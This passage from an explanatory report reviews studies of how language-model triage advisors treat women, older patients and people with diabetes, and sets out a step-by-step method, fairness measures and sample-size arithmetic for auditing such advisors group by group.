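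The table below shows the net difference, calculated from the published flip rates and ratios using the earlier formula. A positive number means the woman's version got the less urgent rating more often than the man's, and a negative number means the opposite.

| Model | Ages 18–44 | Ages 45–64 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.6 points | 2.6 points | 3.9 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1 points | 5.8 points | 3.3 points |
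| GPT-4.1 Nano | −1.1 points | 0.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | −1.3 points | 0.2 points | −0.2 points |
| Nemotron 3 Super | −3.4 points | 1.0 point | −2.5 points |

Three of the five models rated women aged 65 and over as less urgent than men of that age. GPT-4.1 Nano showed almost no bias overall, partly because its bias against younger men offset its bias against older women. DeepSeek's net difference between women and men was smallest in the oldest group, although Young and Matthews describe women's disadvantage as increasing with age in DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-4.1 Nano.

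They also call this pattern the reverse of the human one. They cite research by Vaccarino and colleagues in which women under 50 hospitalized with a heart attack died at more than twice the rate of men the same age, a gap that disappeared after age 74. But that research counted deaths among patients already in the hospital, and survival depends on much besides triage, so the comparison doesn't establish that models and nurses err in opposite directions.

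Young and Matthews also conclude that age accounts for part of DeepSeek's bias against women, but they base this on a drop in the ratio that is not evidence about age. The ratio was 1.25 when they removed the name and sex but kept the age, and 1.00 when they removed the age as well, but these figures come from different comparisons. For the 1.25, they compared each shortened case with the original, which still stated the patient's sex. For the 1.00, they compared two shortened versions with identical text, which should give a ratio close to 1 whatever role age plays.

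The same data could answer the more useful question of whether stating an older patient's age raises or lowers DeepSeek's urgency rating. DeepSeek rated thousands of cases both with age as the only personal detail and with no personal details, so researchers could compare its average ratings of the two versions for patients over 65.

### Why caution is not the same as recognition

A model could send a confused 80-year-old woman to the hospital because of her age alone, or because confusion that began yesterday, together with fast breathing, suggests an infection. The advice would be the same, but only in the second case would the model have detected signs of illness.

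Suppose 1,000 people aged 80 and over ask about confusion or breathlessness, and 120 of them have an infection, a heart attack or another emergency. One advisor sends 90% of the 1,000 to the hospital based only on age, while another bases its advice on the details of each case.

| | Looks only at age | Responds to the details |
|---|---|---|
| People with an emergency sent to the hospital | 108 of 120 | 108 of 120 |
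| Other people sent to the hospital | 792 of 880 | 264 of 880 |
| Chance that a person sent has an emergency | 12% | 29% |

A test made up only of emergencies would give both advisors a miss rate of 10%. Their results differ only when the test also includes older people with similar complaints but no emergency. For the advisor that uses only age, the 12% is the share of emergencies among everyone who asked, so its advice doesn't help identify who is ill.

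A recommendation based on age alone may be enough for someone at home if it sends them to the right place. But it doesn't help a triage nurse decide what to do next, because a suspected heart attack requires an electrocardiogram within minutes, while a suspected serious infection requires blood tests and early antibiotics.

Wong's experiment doesn't answer the question either. The 65-year-old patient had a persistent headache with blurred vision and morning nausea, which are warning signs at any age. A model that sends this patient to the hospital might still fail to recognize an infection in a confused patient or a heart attack in a breathless one.

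Data on real patients would make a better test, because doctors eventually learn what was wrong with most of them. Nedos and colleagues had the ages of all 39,375 patients in their Thessaloniki study, but they grouped their results by clinic and by admission, not by adult age. In their study, GPT-5 Instant rated patients as slightly more urgent on average than the doctors did, yet it predicted admission for fewer than a quarter of the patients whom the doctors admitted. Older people usually make up a large share of admissions, so many of those errors may have involved older patients.

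Even a breakdown by age could mislead if the age groups have different diseases. *Benchmarking large language models for personalized, biomarker-based health intervention recommendations* found that models' accuracy appeared to vary with age. But the models identified common degenerative diseases more reliably than rare hormonal ones, and those diseases tend to affect people of different ages. At least part of the apparent age gap may therefore have come from which diseases the patients had.

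### Emergencies caused by diabetes

A model may miss an emergency caused by diabetes, such as ketoacidosis or dangerously low blood sugar, or it may not suspect a heart attack when a patient with diabetes has no chest pain. A model that does well at the first task could still do poorly at the second, because the clues differ. Ketoacidosis usually comes with thirst, frequent urination and abnormal test results, all of which point to diabetes, but a history of diabetes may be one of the few reasons to suspect a painless heart attack.

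Existing tests cover emergencies caused by diabetes. ChatGPT Health, for example, underrated the urgency of ketoacidosis in 5 of 32 answers about a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes. That patient had high blood sugar, so the result doesn't show whether the system would recognize ketoacidosis when blood sugar is near normal. The case also doesn't cover low blood sugar, which probably explains much of the extra undertriage that Sax and colleagues found among people taking insulin or a sulfonylurea.

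### Heart attacks without chest pain in people with diabetes

No published study seems to have tested whether a history of diabetes makes a language model suspect a heart attack in someone without chest pain. The closest experiment, *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (Gupta, Kumar and Dang, 2026), simulated a crowded outpatient department in the Indian city of Jabalpur, using invented patients with many different illnesses. Of the 368 patients, 120 had mild symptoms and a medical history that alone revealed the danger. One man, for example, had a mild headache and dizziness, but his history included a brief blockage of blood flow to the brain six months earlier, which is a warning of stroke.

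Of these 120 patients, 61 had diabetes. The researchers instructed Claude Sonnet to take each patient's history into account, and it rated 118 of the 120 as more urgent than their symptoms alone seemed to warrant. Those 118 included at least 59 of the 61 patients with diabetes.

This high rate is weak evidence of medical judgment, because every patient with a medical history was supposed to be in danger. A model that raised the urgency for anyone with a medical history would have scored 100%. To rule that out, Gupta and colleagues would have needed to include patients with the same histories and harmless complaints. They also didn't report separate results for diabetes, and the hidden danger they mention for diabetes is ketoacidosis, not a heart attack.

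Their simulation does illustrate how raising urgency so freely can lengthen waits for high-urgency patients. With fixed triage rules, 36 patients per session were rated high-urgency, and they waited about 1 minute on average. With the full AI system, which also raised the urgency of patients whose condition seemed to worsen in the queue, about 178 were rated high-urgency, and they waited an average of 52 minutes.

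The largest relevant study of real patients excluded painless heart attacks. In *Large language models for acute coronary syndrome triage at first medical contact*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed TriageMaster-70B, a model that identifies acute coronary syndrome from patients' accounts, medical histories and vital signs, without an electrocardiogram or troponin result. Among 16,428 patients from four Chinese hospitals, it detected 95.3% of cases, compared with 91.0% for a panel of 20 cardiologists. The patients included 1,295 with diabetes, but everyone in the study had come to the emergency department with chest pain, so it could not have included someone with diabetes whose heart attack caused only breathlessness.

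The model's training may also have made it less suited to such a patient. The researchers taught it to reason in steps, and in their example the first step is to assess the character and severity of the chest pain. That step doesn't help with a patient who has no pain. It is unknown whether the model would then give enough weight to diabetes and breathlessness.

Separate results for people with diabetes would be useful even for chest pain, and the study probably has enough data for them. If these patients had an acute coronary syndrome as often as the rest, there were about 410 cases among them, enough to estimate the model's detection rate to within about 2 percentage points.

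A direct test would describe a patient with breathlessness and nausea but no chest pain, once with a history of diabetes and once without. A higher urgency rating for the patient with diabetes would be a good result, but it would not prove that the model accounts for the way diabetes can hide the pain of a heart attack. The model could raise the urgency only because people with diabetes have more heart attacks of every kind.

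Testing the same pair of patients, but with chest pain, would help to separate the two explanations. In the US registry, about 38% of heart attacks in people with diabetes were painless, compared with 31% in other people. If, for illustration, diabetes doubled the overall risk of a heart attack, painless heart attacks would be about 2.5 times as common in people with diabetes as in others (2 × 38 ÷ 31), and heart attacks with chest pain would be about 1.8 times as common (2 × 62 ÷ 69). A model that had learned only that diabetes raises heart risk would increase its estimate for the patient with diabetes by about the same factor with or without chest pain. A model that had also learned that diabetes can hide the pain of a heart attack would increase it more when there was no chest pain.

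## What happens when the patient's account is incomplete or informal

In most of the tests described so far, a researcher or clinician wrote the case and decided what to include, but at home the patient decides. The 78-year-old woman might type that she feels sick and worn out, and leave out her breathlessness because she blames her age, and her diabetes because she has had it for 20 years. An AI advisor would then have less information, and less reason for concern, than a triage nurse who could watch her cross the room.

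### Headache consultations with most of the history removed

In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) measured how missing information affects a model's advice. They simulated consultations about headache and facial pain, because doctors diagnose these almost entirely from what the patient tells them. The simulated patients were divided roughly equally among 33 diagnoses. A program chose symptoms that met the international criteria for each patient's diagnosis and filled in other details at random. It also assigned each patient a conversational style, such as rambling, guarded or likely to play down pain. A scripted doctor asked questions in fixed wording, and a small language model wrote the patient's replies.

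The full script covered 40 features of the headache. Auger and Scott randomly assigned each consultation to include 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the history, so in the shortest consultations the doctor asked about only eight features. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini read the transcripts and chose between the emergency department, a review within 48 hours, a routine appointment in one to six months, and no follow-up. For seven dangerous conditions, including meningitis and bleeding around the brain, the researchers counted the last two choices as unsafe.

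| | Full history | One-fifth of the history |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe triage of emergencies, GPT-5.2 | 7.0% | 42.9% |
| Unsafe triage of emergencies, GPT-5-mini | 9.3% | 54.8% |
| Declined to decide about a test, GPT-5.2 | 5.2% | 13.8% |
| Declined to decide about a test, GPT-5-mini | 3.5% | 7.2% |

GPT-5.2's percentages are consistent with 3 unsafe answers out of 43 when given the full history and 18 out of 42 when given the shortest. With so few answers, the exact rates are uncertain, but the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

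A careful doctor considers more diagnoses when they know less about a patient, but GPT-5.2 listed about 5.3 per patient however much of the history it was given. With the full history, its list included the right diagnosis 97.5% of the time. With a fifth of the history, both models recognized every migraine but listed meningitis and bleeding around the brain for no more than half of the patients who had them. Auger and Scott think the models treat an unmentioned symptom as absent. The main clue to bleeding around the brain is that the headache starts suddenly, and if the doctor never asks how it began, the other symptoms can look like a migraine.

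Some features of the experiment may have led the models to underrate emergencies. Every transcript ended by stating that the neurological examination was normal. A patient at home could not report this, and it makes several of the emergencies seem less likely. The models could decline to decide about a scan but not about triage, and they could not ask questions. No doctors read the same transcripts, so nobody knows how many emergencies a doctor would have underrated from eight answers. The scoring was lenient, though, because it counted a review within 48 hours as safe even for meningitis, which can kill within a day.

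Auger and Scott also report that, when given 40% or less of the history, both models rejected a lumbar puncture for every patient who needed one to check for bleeding around the brain. A lumbar puncture takes fluid from around the spinal cord and can reveal bleeding that a scan missed. Only about 30 of the 1,000 patients had this diagnosis, and about 12 of those would have had a history that short, so this result covers a dozen people at most.

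### Unsafe advice for women and men

GPT-5.2 gave unsafe triage advice to 23.5% of the women and 7.3% of the men with an emergency (p = 0.025). GPT-5-mini did so for 28.4% of the women and 14.5% of the men, a difference that could be due to chance. The published odds ratio of 3.2 for GPT-5.2 is the ratio of its two percentages. Those percentages fit 19 of 81 women and 4 of 55 men, which would give an odds ratio of about 3.9.

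The women and men Auger and Scott compared each had their own diagnosis, symptoms, way of talking and amount of missing history. Auger and Scott did not repeat the same case with only the patient's sex changed, or adjust for any of these differences. The gap could come from the patient's sex, or the women could have had harder cases.

Missing history alone would probably explain only part of the gap. If 30% of the women and 20% of the men had the shortest histories and everyone else had a full one, GPT-5.2 would give unsafe advice to 17.8% of the women and 14.2% of the men, based on its rates for those two levels of history. That difference of 3.6 percentage points is less than a quarter of the 16-point gap in the study.

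The mix of diagnoses could matter more. Auger and Scott counted idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH) as an emergency when the patient had signs of raised pressure. In Wong's headache experiment, models often recommended a doctor's appointment to young women whose symptoms they attributed to IIH. If more of the simulated women than men had IIH, the women would get more unsafe advice even from a model that ignored sex. Auger and Scott did not try to match the real share of women among patients with each disease. But if a coin toss had decided each patient's sex, a split as uneven as 81 to 55 would happen only about 3% of the time, so the program may have linked sex to some diagnoses.

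Those 136 patients are also fewer than the roughly 210 emergencies the simulation should have contained. The missing patients may have been those whose shortened transcripts never mentioned their sex. If so, the comparison left out many of the patients whose transcripts gave the models the least information.

GPT-5-mini shows a gap in the same direction, but this adds little support because it was tested on the same transcripts. A swap test on these emergencies would show whether the patient's sex causes the gap, and Auger and Scott note that their method can produce such variations cheaply. Until someone runs that test, their result is a reason to suspect that GPT-5.2 undertriages women with headaches, but not proof that sex is the cause.

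### More scans for older patients

GPT-5.2 recommended a head CT scan for 88.1% of patients over 70 and 38.3% of those under 30. Auger and Scott call this an age-related bias. Some of the difference is medically justified, because a new headache is more likely to have a serious cause in an older person, and the researchers treat migraine after 50 as a usual reason for a scan.

However, only 7 of the 33 diagnoses in the simulation counted as emergencies, so many of the older patients for whom GPT-5.2 recommended a scan must have had headaches that were not dangerous. The model seems to have relied heavily on age, so these recommendations don't show that it recognized the dangerous headaches.

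The caution did not extend to medicines either. GPT-5-mini recommended codeine, which is riskier for older people, for 19.0% of patients over 70 and 13.1% of those under 30. The difference could be due to chance.

### Typos, hedging and dramatic wording

A patient can mention every symptom and still get different advice because of how she writes. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested four older models, including GPT-4, on questions from an online health forum and on fictional messages from cancer patients. The researchers rewrote each message in nine ways meant to preserve its medical content, then checked whether the model still gave the same advice about managing at home, seeing a clinician and having a test.

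The table covers six of the nine rewrites and the advice about managing at home. The figures are percentage points above the changes that occurred when the researchers reran the original message.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Changed to managing at home when doctors disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic or colloquial wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
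| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (could be chance) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* overstates this result. It reports that suggestions to manage at home rose by 7 to 9 percent, but those figures cover changes in advice in either direction. The average shift towards managing at home was about 4.6 percentage points. Typos made the advice less consistent, but not clearly less cautious.

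Under most of the rewrites, the models withdrew advice to see a clinician more often from women than from men, including when doctors thought the patient should be seen. When the rewrite added extra spaces, the models made about 7 percentage points more errors for women. Men's advice about managing at home changed more often, but women were still more likely to be wrongly told to manage at home.

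The researchers compared each rewritten message with its original, so the evidence that wording matters is fairly direct. The comparison between women and men is weaker because they were different people with different complaints. If more of the women's problems were borderline between home care and a clinic visit, any rewrite would change the advice for more of them. The gap also appeared when the researchers removed all signs of sex and grouped patients by the sex each model guessed. The models may have been reacting to that guess, but the guess may have depended on the complaint.

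Writing style could also put women at a disadvantage, even if a model gives the same advice to men and women who write the same way. Gourabathina and colleagues chose uncertain and dramatic wording partly because earlier research associates both with female authors. If women do write this way more often, a model that gives worse advice in response to such wording will give women worse advice on average. A swap test that changes only the patient's gender would not detect this, because the wording stays the same.

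*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, asked ten physicians and five models the same three questions about home care, visits and tests. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewording often made this worse. The earlier study had found a shift towards less care. Both results can be right, since the studies used different models and asked their questions differently, but together they give no reason to expect that informal writing always leads to undertriage.

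Both studies found that changes in wording make models less reliable. GPT-4o matched the physicians on the original messages (91.7% correct versus 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by 10 points when the wording was more dramatic. The changes could be as small as adding "really" to a patient's statement that her arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes.

The researchers also ran a separate analysis of only the cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same after the rewrite. On these cases, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2, while the physicians' changed by less than a point. Choosing cases this way partly explains why the physicians' accuracy barely changed, but it does not explain the models' errors. The main results do not show whether women or men fared worse, because they combine gender swaps in both directions.

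### Members of the public with a chatbot

Real users leave things out. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes a randomized trial in which Andrew Bean and colleagues studied this with nearly 1,300 people online. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother who was always breathless and exhausted. They had to work out what might be wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a family doctor or going to an emergency department. One group used a language model, while the control group used whatever else they liked, such as an online search or their own judgment.

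The people who used a language model made no better decisions than the control group. The newsletter Sensible Medicine reports that only about 43% of triage decisions were correct. But the same models had done well on standard tests without a human user, so the conversation between user and model caused much of the failure.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. According to the publisher's summary (Nature Asia, 2026), participants often gave the model incomplete or wrong information, and the model sometimes replied with misleading or wrong information. The University of Oxford adds that people often didn't know what information the model needed, that small differences in a question could produce very different answers, and that users struggled to tell good advice from bad when a reply contained both.

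The participants were given every relevant fact and still left some out. A real patient has to notice her symptoms first, and may be frightened or confused. But she also knows how she feels and has more reason to persist, so the trial could either understate or exaggerate the problem. A first version of the paper appeared in 2025, so the models tested are older than those people use now. The university's account doesn't include separate results for scenarios about women or older people.

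In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that drawing a diagnosis out of an incomplete account is a core clinical skill, and that human clinicians are still better at it than AI. In the emergency department test of OpenAI's o1, the model worked from information about patients whom hospital staff had already questioned. R&D World reports that its lead over two physicians was largest at check-in, when least was known, and narrowed to between 2 and 10 percent later. The test shows that a model can reason well from a short professional record, but not that it can get the same facts from a patient.

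### Whether follow-up questions repair the loss

An AI advisor could ask for what the patient left out. By a rough estimate from the headache simulation, if GPT-5.2 had obtained every missing answer in the shortest consultations, its rate of unsafe triage might have fallen from about 43% to 7%. It would have had to notice that something was missing, ask about it and receive an accurate reply.

The most prominent evidence that models can ask useful questions comes from Microsoft's MAI-DxO. Microsoft announced its latest results in October 2026 in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026), alongside a paper in *Science*. The system has language models act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and decide whether to ask another question, order a test or commit to an answer. It also weighs what each test is likely to reveal against its cost.

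Researchers tested the AI system MAI-DxO on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to a Korean news report (Park, 2026), it was 83% accurate, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and the internet and 22% for physicians who could not. On a separate set of emergency department cases, which are closer to triage, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Park also reports TechCrunch's objection that the physicians were generalists, whereas hospitals would usually give the hardest cases to specialists or teams.

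These results show that a model can gather information step by step and use it well. But the system could also order tests, such as blood tests, that a patient at home can't have in the middle of a chat, so the results don't show how much its questions contributed. The score measured whether the final diagnosis was right, not how quickly the system recognized danger. The patients were simulated, so none of them forgot a symptom or blamed it on stress. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish what would happen to patients. A study with real patients at a Boston hospital should help, though EconoTimes describes it as planned and Park as already under way.

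Microsoft publicized average results, and the news coverage gives no separate figures for women, older people or people with diabetes. The system got about 52 of the 304 hard cases wrong, and those errors could be spread evenly or concentrated in one group. Even with a breakdown by sex, the study would be too small to detect a modest gap in accuracy between men and women. If half the patients were women, it could estimate that gap only to within about 8 percentage points.

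Other studies provide less evidence on whether asking clarifying questions makes advice safer. The test of ChatGPT Health could not measure this because its instructions suppressed such questions, as Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. In the Mass General Brigham study, where 21 models did poorly at listing possible diagnoses early on, the researchers supplied each new piece of information themselves. They also switched off the models' reasoning and web search, Fierce Healthcare reports, so the results may underestimate what the models can do.

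*Comparative Performance of agentic AI and Physicians in Taking Clinical History* describes a system that comes closer to what a chatbot would need to do. It checks each part of a standard medical history for gaps and keeps asking questions until it has enough detail. The researchers tested it on 52 published case reports and 20 invented scenarios with simulated patients. But the system's task was to take a good history, and a model with a complete history can still give the wrong advice, as GPT-5.2 did in 7% of the headache emergencies.

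A model that chooses its own questions may also fail to ask the right ones when the symptoms are misleading. If the 78-year-old woman types only that she feels sick and worn out, a model whose leading diagnosis is a stomach infection will ask what she has eaten and whether she has a fever. It will ask whether she gets out of breath crossing a room only if its possible diagnoses already include a heart problem. Follow-up questions could then widen the gap between patients, because they would most help those whose first message already pointed to the right illness.

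## How to audit an AI advisor group by group

An audit should find out whether an AI advisor misses more seriously ill people in one group than in another, and why. Swap tests show whether a label such as "woman" changes the advice, but not who is ill. Tests on real patients count the errors without showing their cause. An audit needs both, and a sensible order is:

1. Decide in advance which advice counts as urgent, which groups to compare and how large a gap would matter.
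2. Collect cases with confirmed diagnoses, along with people who had similar complaints and turned out to be well.
3. Sort the cases by patient group and by whether the patient had the expected symptoms.
4. Run the real cases, and run swapped versions alongside them.
5. Repeat every prompt, and vary the wording and the answer format.
6. Calculate each group's results with margins of error.
7. Repeat the audit whenever the model changes.

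The first step stops auditors from changing the standard after they see the results. Young and Matthews fixed their thresholds and three of their four hypotheses before testing any model. They rewrote the fourth because both models in a trial already met the original standard, and they disclosed the change.

### Confirmed diagnoses as the reference

When an audit scores a model against nurses' past triage levels, the model scores better if it repeats the nurses' mistakes. *EQUITRIAGE* has this problem because it counts a case as undertriaged when the model's level is less urgent than the nurse's. Young and Matthews acknowledge that this measures disagreement with the nurse rather than danger to the patient.

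A better reference is what turned out to be wrong with the patient. For a heart attack, establishing that requires troponin results and physicians who judge each case without seeing the model's advice. Hospital records have selective labels, meaning that only tested patients have results, so the auditor also has to find out what happened to untested patients over the next month.

Judging a model against diagnoses also introduces hindsight. Guerra-Adames and colleagues point out that triage has no gold standard, and that outcomes can't account for everything a nurse knew at the time. Clinicians who don't know the diagnosis should therefore read exactly what the model read and choose an urgency level. Their ratings help separate avoidable misses from those nobody could have prevented, but shouldn't replace the diagnosis, because these clinicians may overlook the same patients.

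An audit needs more than one clinician to judge how urgent each case is. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a physician re-examine 15 contested answers about the ChatGPT Health vignettes, and the urgency level the physician chose fell within the accepted range for only six.

### Sorting cases by group and symptoms

The auditor should calculate separate miss rates for typical and atypical cases in each patient group. Comparing typical with atypical cases within a group shows how much more often the model misses patients with unusual symptoms. Comparing groups within the atypical cases shows whether the model misses some groups more often than others when their symptoms are similar. The auditor should define "atypical" by the missing feature, such as a heart attack without chest pain, and divide the cases further if there are enough of them. Every category should also include people who were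 not seriously ill, to reveal overtriage.

An audit can overlook a group because of how the records were kept. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the 29 STANDING Together recommendations, which drew on more than 350 people from 58 countries. It recommends that anyone who publishes a health dataset report which groups are missing, how many people have an attribute listed as "unknown" or "other", and whether some groups have more missing data than others. If a hospital records diabetes only when someone asks about it, some people with diabetes will end up in the comparison group and make a real difference between the groups look smaller.

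Measurements can also be wrong more often in one group. Alderman and colleagues give the example of pulse oximeters, which overestimate oxygen levels in people with darker skin, so two patients with the same reading may not be equally ill. This matters for triage because the Emergency Severity Index treats a reading below 92% as a warning sign.

### Swapped cases and real cases side by side

The two kinds of test are more informative together than apart:

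| Real cases | Swap test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More misses in one group | Label lowers that group's urgency | The model responds to who the patient is |
| More misses in one group | No consistent effect | The group has harder cases or describes them differently |
| Similar miss rates | Label lowers one group's urgency | Easier cases offset the effect, or it is too small to show |
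| Similar miss rates | No consistent effect | No sign of either problem, if the audit is large enough |

A swap should change only the label, which is harder in some languages. Guerra-Adames and colleagues scored how similar the original and rewritten notes were in meaning, with 1 being identical. The English notes averaged 0.9996. The French notes averaged lower, at 0.9694, because French articles and adjectives change with the patient's sex.

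A model can also pass a swap test by ignoring everything the auditor adds. Aljohani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B further on triage cases, and the resulting model seldom reacted to social details. To check whether it was ignoring all additions, they added findings that should make a child's case more urgent. The model raised the urgency every time the child was having a seizure and 89.5% of the time when the child was newly confused. An audit for older adults could add new confusion or fast breathing in the same way.

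When the two versions differ in age or diabetes, the right advice may differ too. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) had physicians and health equity experts judge pairs of answers from Med-PaLM 2, an older Google medical model, for bias and say whether the ideal answers would differ. When the ideal answers were the same, raters reported more bias in pairs whose actual answers differed, as one would hope. When the ideal answers differed, the raters' judgments of bias had no clear relationship to how similar the actual answers were. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that their method needs more work for such pairs, which an audit of age or diabetes would produce.

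### Repeats, wording and answer format

Running each version of a case only once exaggerates how often the patient's group changes the advice. Suppose a model recommends emergency care in 70% of runs for a man and 50% for a woman with the same symptoms. With one run of each, only the man is sent to emergency care 35% of the time (0.7 × 0.5), and only the woman 15% of the time (0.3 × 0.5). The advice therefore differs in 50% of pairs (the flip rate), although the true difference between the two rates is 20 percentage points. Running each version ten or more times would let an auditor estimate the two rates directly.

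Some models are too inconsistent to audit for bias. Aljohani and colleagues ran 352 cases five times through each of ten models. MedGemma-4B-PT, a small medical model, gave the same rating in all five runs for only 3.7% of the cases, so the researchers left it out of the bias tests.

The auditor should also present each case in a clinician's words and in a patient's, and ask for both a fixed choice and a free answer. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues put the four emergency vignettes in a patient's words, the undertriage rate was 21% with a fixed choice and 50% with a free answer. The urgency scale should include a level for same-day care, because leaving it out caused many of the apparent errors. People should also check the free answers, because the two language models that sorted them into urgency levels in that study disagreed about 11.5% of them.

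By a keyword count, 60% of the free answers gave advice that depended on information the model did not yet have, such as a blood sugar reading, and 37% included a question for the patient. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore want tests in which researchers write the patient's replies in advance. A script for the 78-year-old woman might have her mention her breathlessness only if the advisor asked about her breathing. The auditor could then also compare how often the advisor asked in each group.

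### Five measures

For a group *g*, let *N* be the number of members with a confirmed urgent illness and *M* the number of those members the advisor rated as not urgent.

- The group's miss rate is *m*(*g*) = *M* / *N*.
- The gap between groups *a* and *b* is *m*(*a*) − *m*(*b*).
- The worst group's rate is the largest *m*(*g*) among all the groups.
- The directional ratio comes from the swap test. It is the number of pairs in which group *a*'s version got the less urgent rating, divided by the number in which group *b*'s version did.
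- Calibration within groups means that a given urgency level carries the same risk for everyone. For each level *k*, the share of people in group *a* at that level who have an urgent illness should equal the share in group *b*. The calibration gap is the largest difference at any level.

The gap in miss rates between groups can be misleading on its own. A model that misses 20% of emergencies in both groups has no gap, but it is worse for everyone than a model that misses 10% in one group and 5% in the other. Comparing the models' miss rates in their worst groups, 20% and 10%, shows this difference. However, miss rates in small groups vary a lot by chance, so the highest rate among many small groups will probably overstate that group's true rate.

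### Why the measures can disagree

An advisor can't always be equal on every measure, even in principle. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this for scores that predict which criminal defendants will reoffend, and the same arithmetic applies to illness. Let *p* be the share of a group that is ill and *V* the share of people sent to the hospital who turn out to be ill. The false alarm rate is the share of people who are not ill but whom the advisor sends anyway. The quantities obey

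false alarm rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *V*) / *V*] × (1 − miss rate).

If *V* and the miss rate are the same in two groups but *p* is not, the false alarm rates must differ. Suppose 8% of people with diabetes who report breathlessness or nausea without chest pain are having a heart attack, compared with 4% of people without diabetes. These figures are invented. If the advisor misses 10% of heart attacks in both groups, and 20% of the people it sends are having one, the results are:

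| Per 10,000 people | With diabetes | Without diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks | 800 | 400 |
| Heart attacks sent to the hospital | 720 | 360 |
| False alarms | 2,880 | 1,440 |
| False alarm rate | 31% | 15% |

Equalizing the false alarm rates would require changing either the miss rates or *V* in at least one group, so someone has to decide which measure matters most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which also contains the proof, suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, while calibration makes a risk score useful to a doctor who applies one cutoff to everyone. An advisor for people at home resembles the screening test, so its miss rates should come first. A tool that gives nurses a risk score also needs good calibration.

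Equal miss rates can be a poor goal, depending on how developers reach them. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) proved that a calibrated model can satisfy only one equal-error condition, such as equal miss rates, and that any method of satisfying it is no better than randomizing some of an existing model's predictions. In medicine, that could mean deliberately giving worse advice to the group that the model serves well.

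Swap tests can conflict with calibration for a different reason: calibration compares real women with real men, while a swap test compares each patient with a copy whose sex has been changed. Despite DeepSeek's bias against women, its calibration gap was 0.013, well below the limit of 0.03 that Young and Matthews had set. They compare this to Chouldechova's result but note that her proof concerns groups, not swapped pairs.

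A swap test and a calibration check can give opposite results. Among the matched Australian patients with chest pain, the men's 30-day risk was about twice the women's. If their descriptions were otherwise alike, a model that ignored sex would pass a swap test perfectly, but men at each urgency level would be about twice as likely as women to be seriously ill. A model that gave women lower ratings could be well calibrated and still fail the swap test. DeepSeek's calibration gap may be low just because its net shift was small. Either way, an auditor who checked only calibration would have missed the bias.

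### How many patients an audit needs

Small audits can't detect gaps that would matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two miss rates, using the usual 5% limit for a chance finding, an auditor needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*m*(*a*)(1 − *m*(*a*)) + *m*(*b*)(1 − *m*(*b*))] / (*m*(*a*) − *m*(*b*))²

confirmed urgent cases in each group. Telling a 10% miss rate from a 15% one takes about 680 per group. Telling 10% from 20% takes about 200, but telling 10% from 12% takes about 3,800.

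An advisor can get a perfect score in a small test and still miss many emergencies in use. If it misses 5% of emergencies, it has a 4.6% chance (0.95 to the power of 60) of getting through a test of 60 emergencies without a miss. A perfect score on 60 emergencies is therefore compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 5%, or about 500 in every 10,000.

Testing 16 variants of one case provides less evidence than testing 16 different cases, because an advisor that misjudges an asthma attack will probably misjudge it again when the patient's race or sex changes. Auditors can correct for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (*v* − 1)*c*, where *v* is the number of variants per case and *c* measures how alike the answers to one case are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

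In the ChatGPT Health test, the errors were spread so unevenly over the four emergency vignettes that *c* is about 0.62. The 64 answers therefore carry about as much information as six independent ones. This makes the margin of error around the 52% rate about 39 percentage points, compared with about 12 if the answers were treated as 64 separate patients. The 39-point figure is rough, because four vignettes are too few to estimate *c* well.

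Running the same prompt repeatedly shows how consistent the advisor is, but it doesn't add patients to the audit. An auditor should average the runs for each case and then calculate the margin of error from the number of cases.

### A worked audit of painless heart attacks in diabetes

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an advisor misses more painless heart attacks in people with diabetes than in people without it. The results below are invented, but they use real percentages from the US registry, where 38% of heart attacks in people with diabetes were painless, compared with 31% in others.

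The auditor counts any advice short of "get emergency care now" as a miss, and decides in advance that a gap of 5 percentage points between groups' miss rates would matter. Detecting a gap that size requires about 680 painless heart attacks in each group. People with diabetes had about 28% of the heart attacks in the registry, so the auditor would need about 6,400 heart attack patients to find 680 with diabetes whose heart attacks were painless. A hospital that treats 500 heart attack patients a year would need about 13 years to see that many, so the audit has to involve many hospitals.

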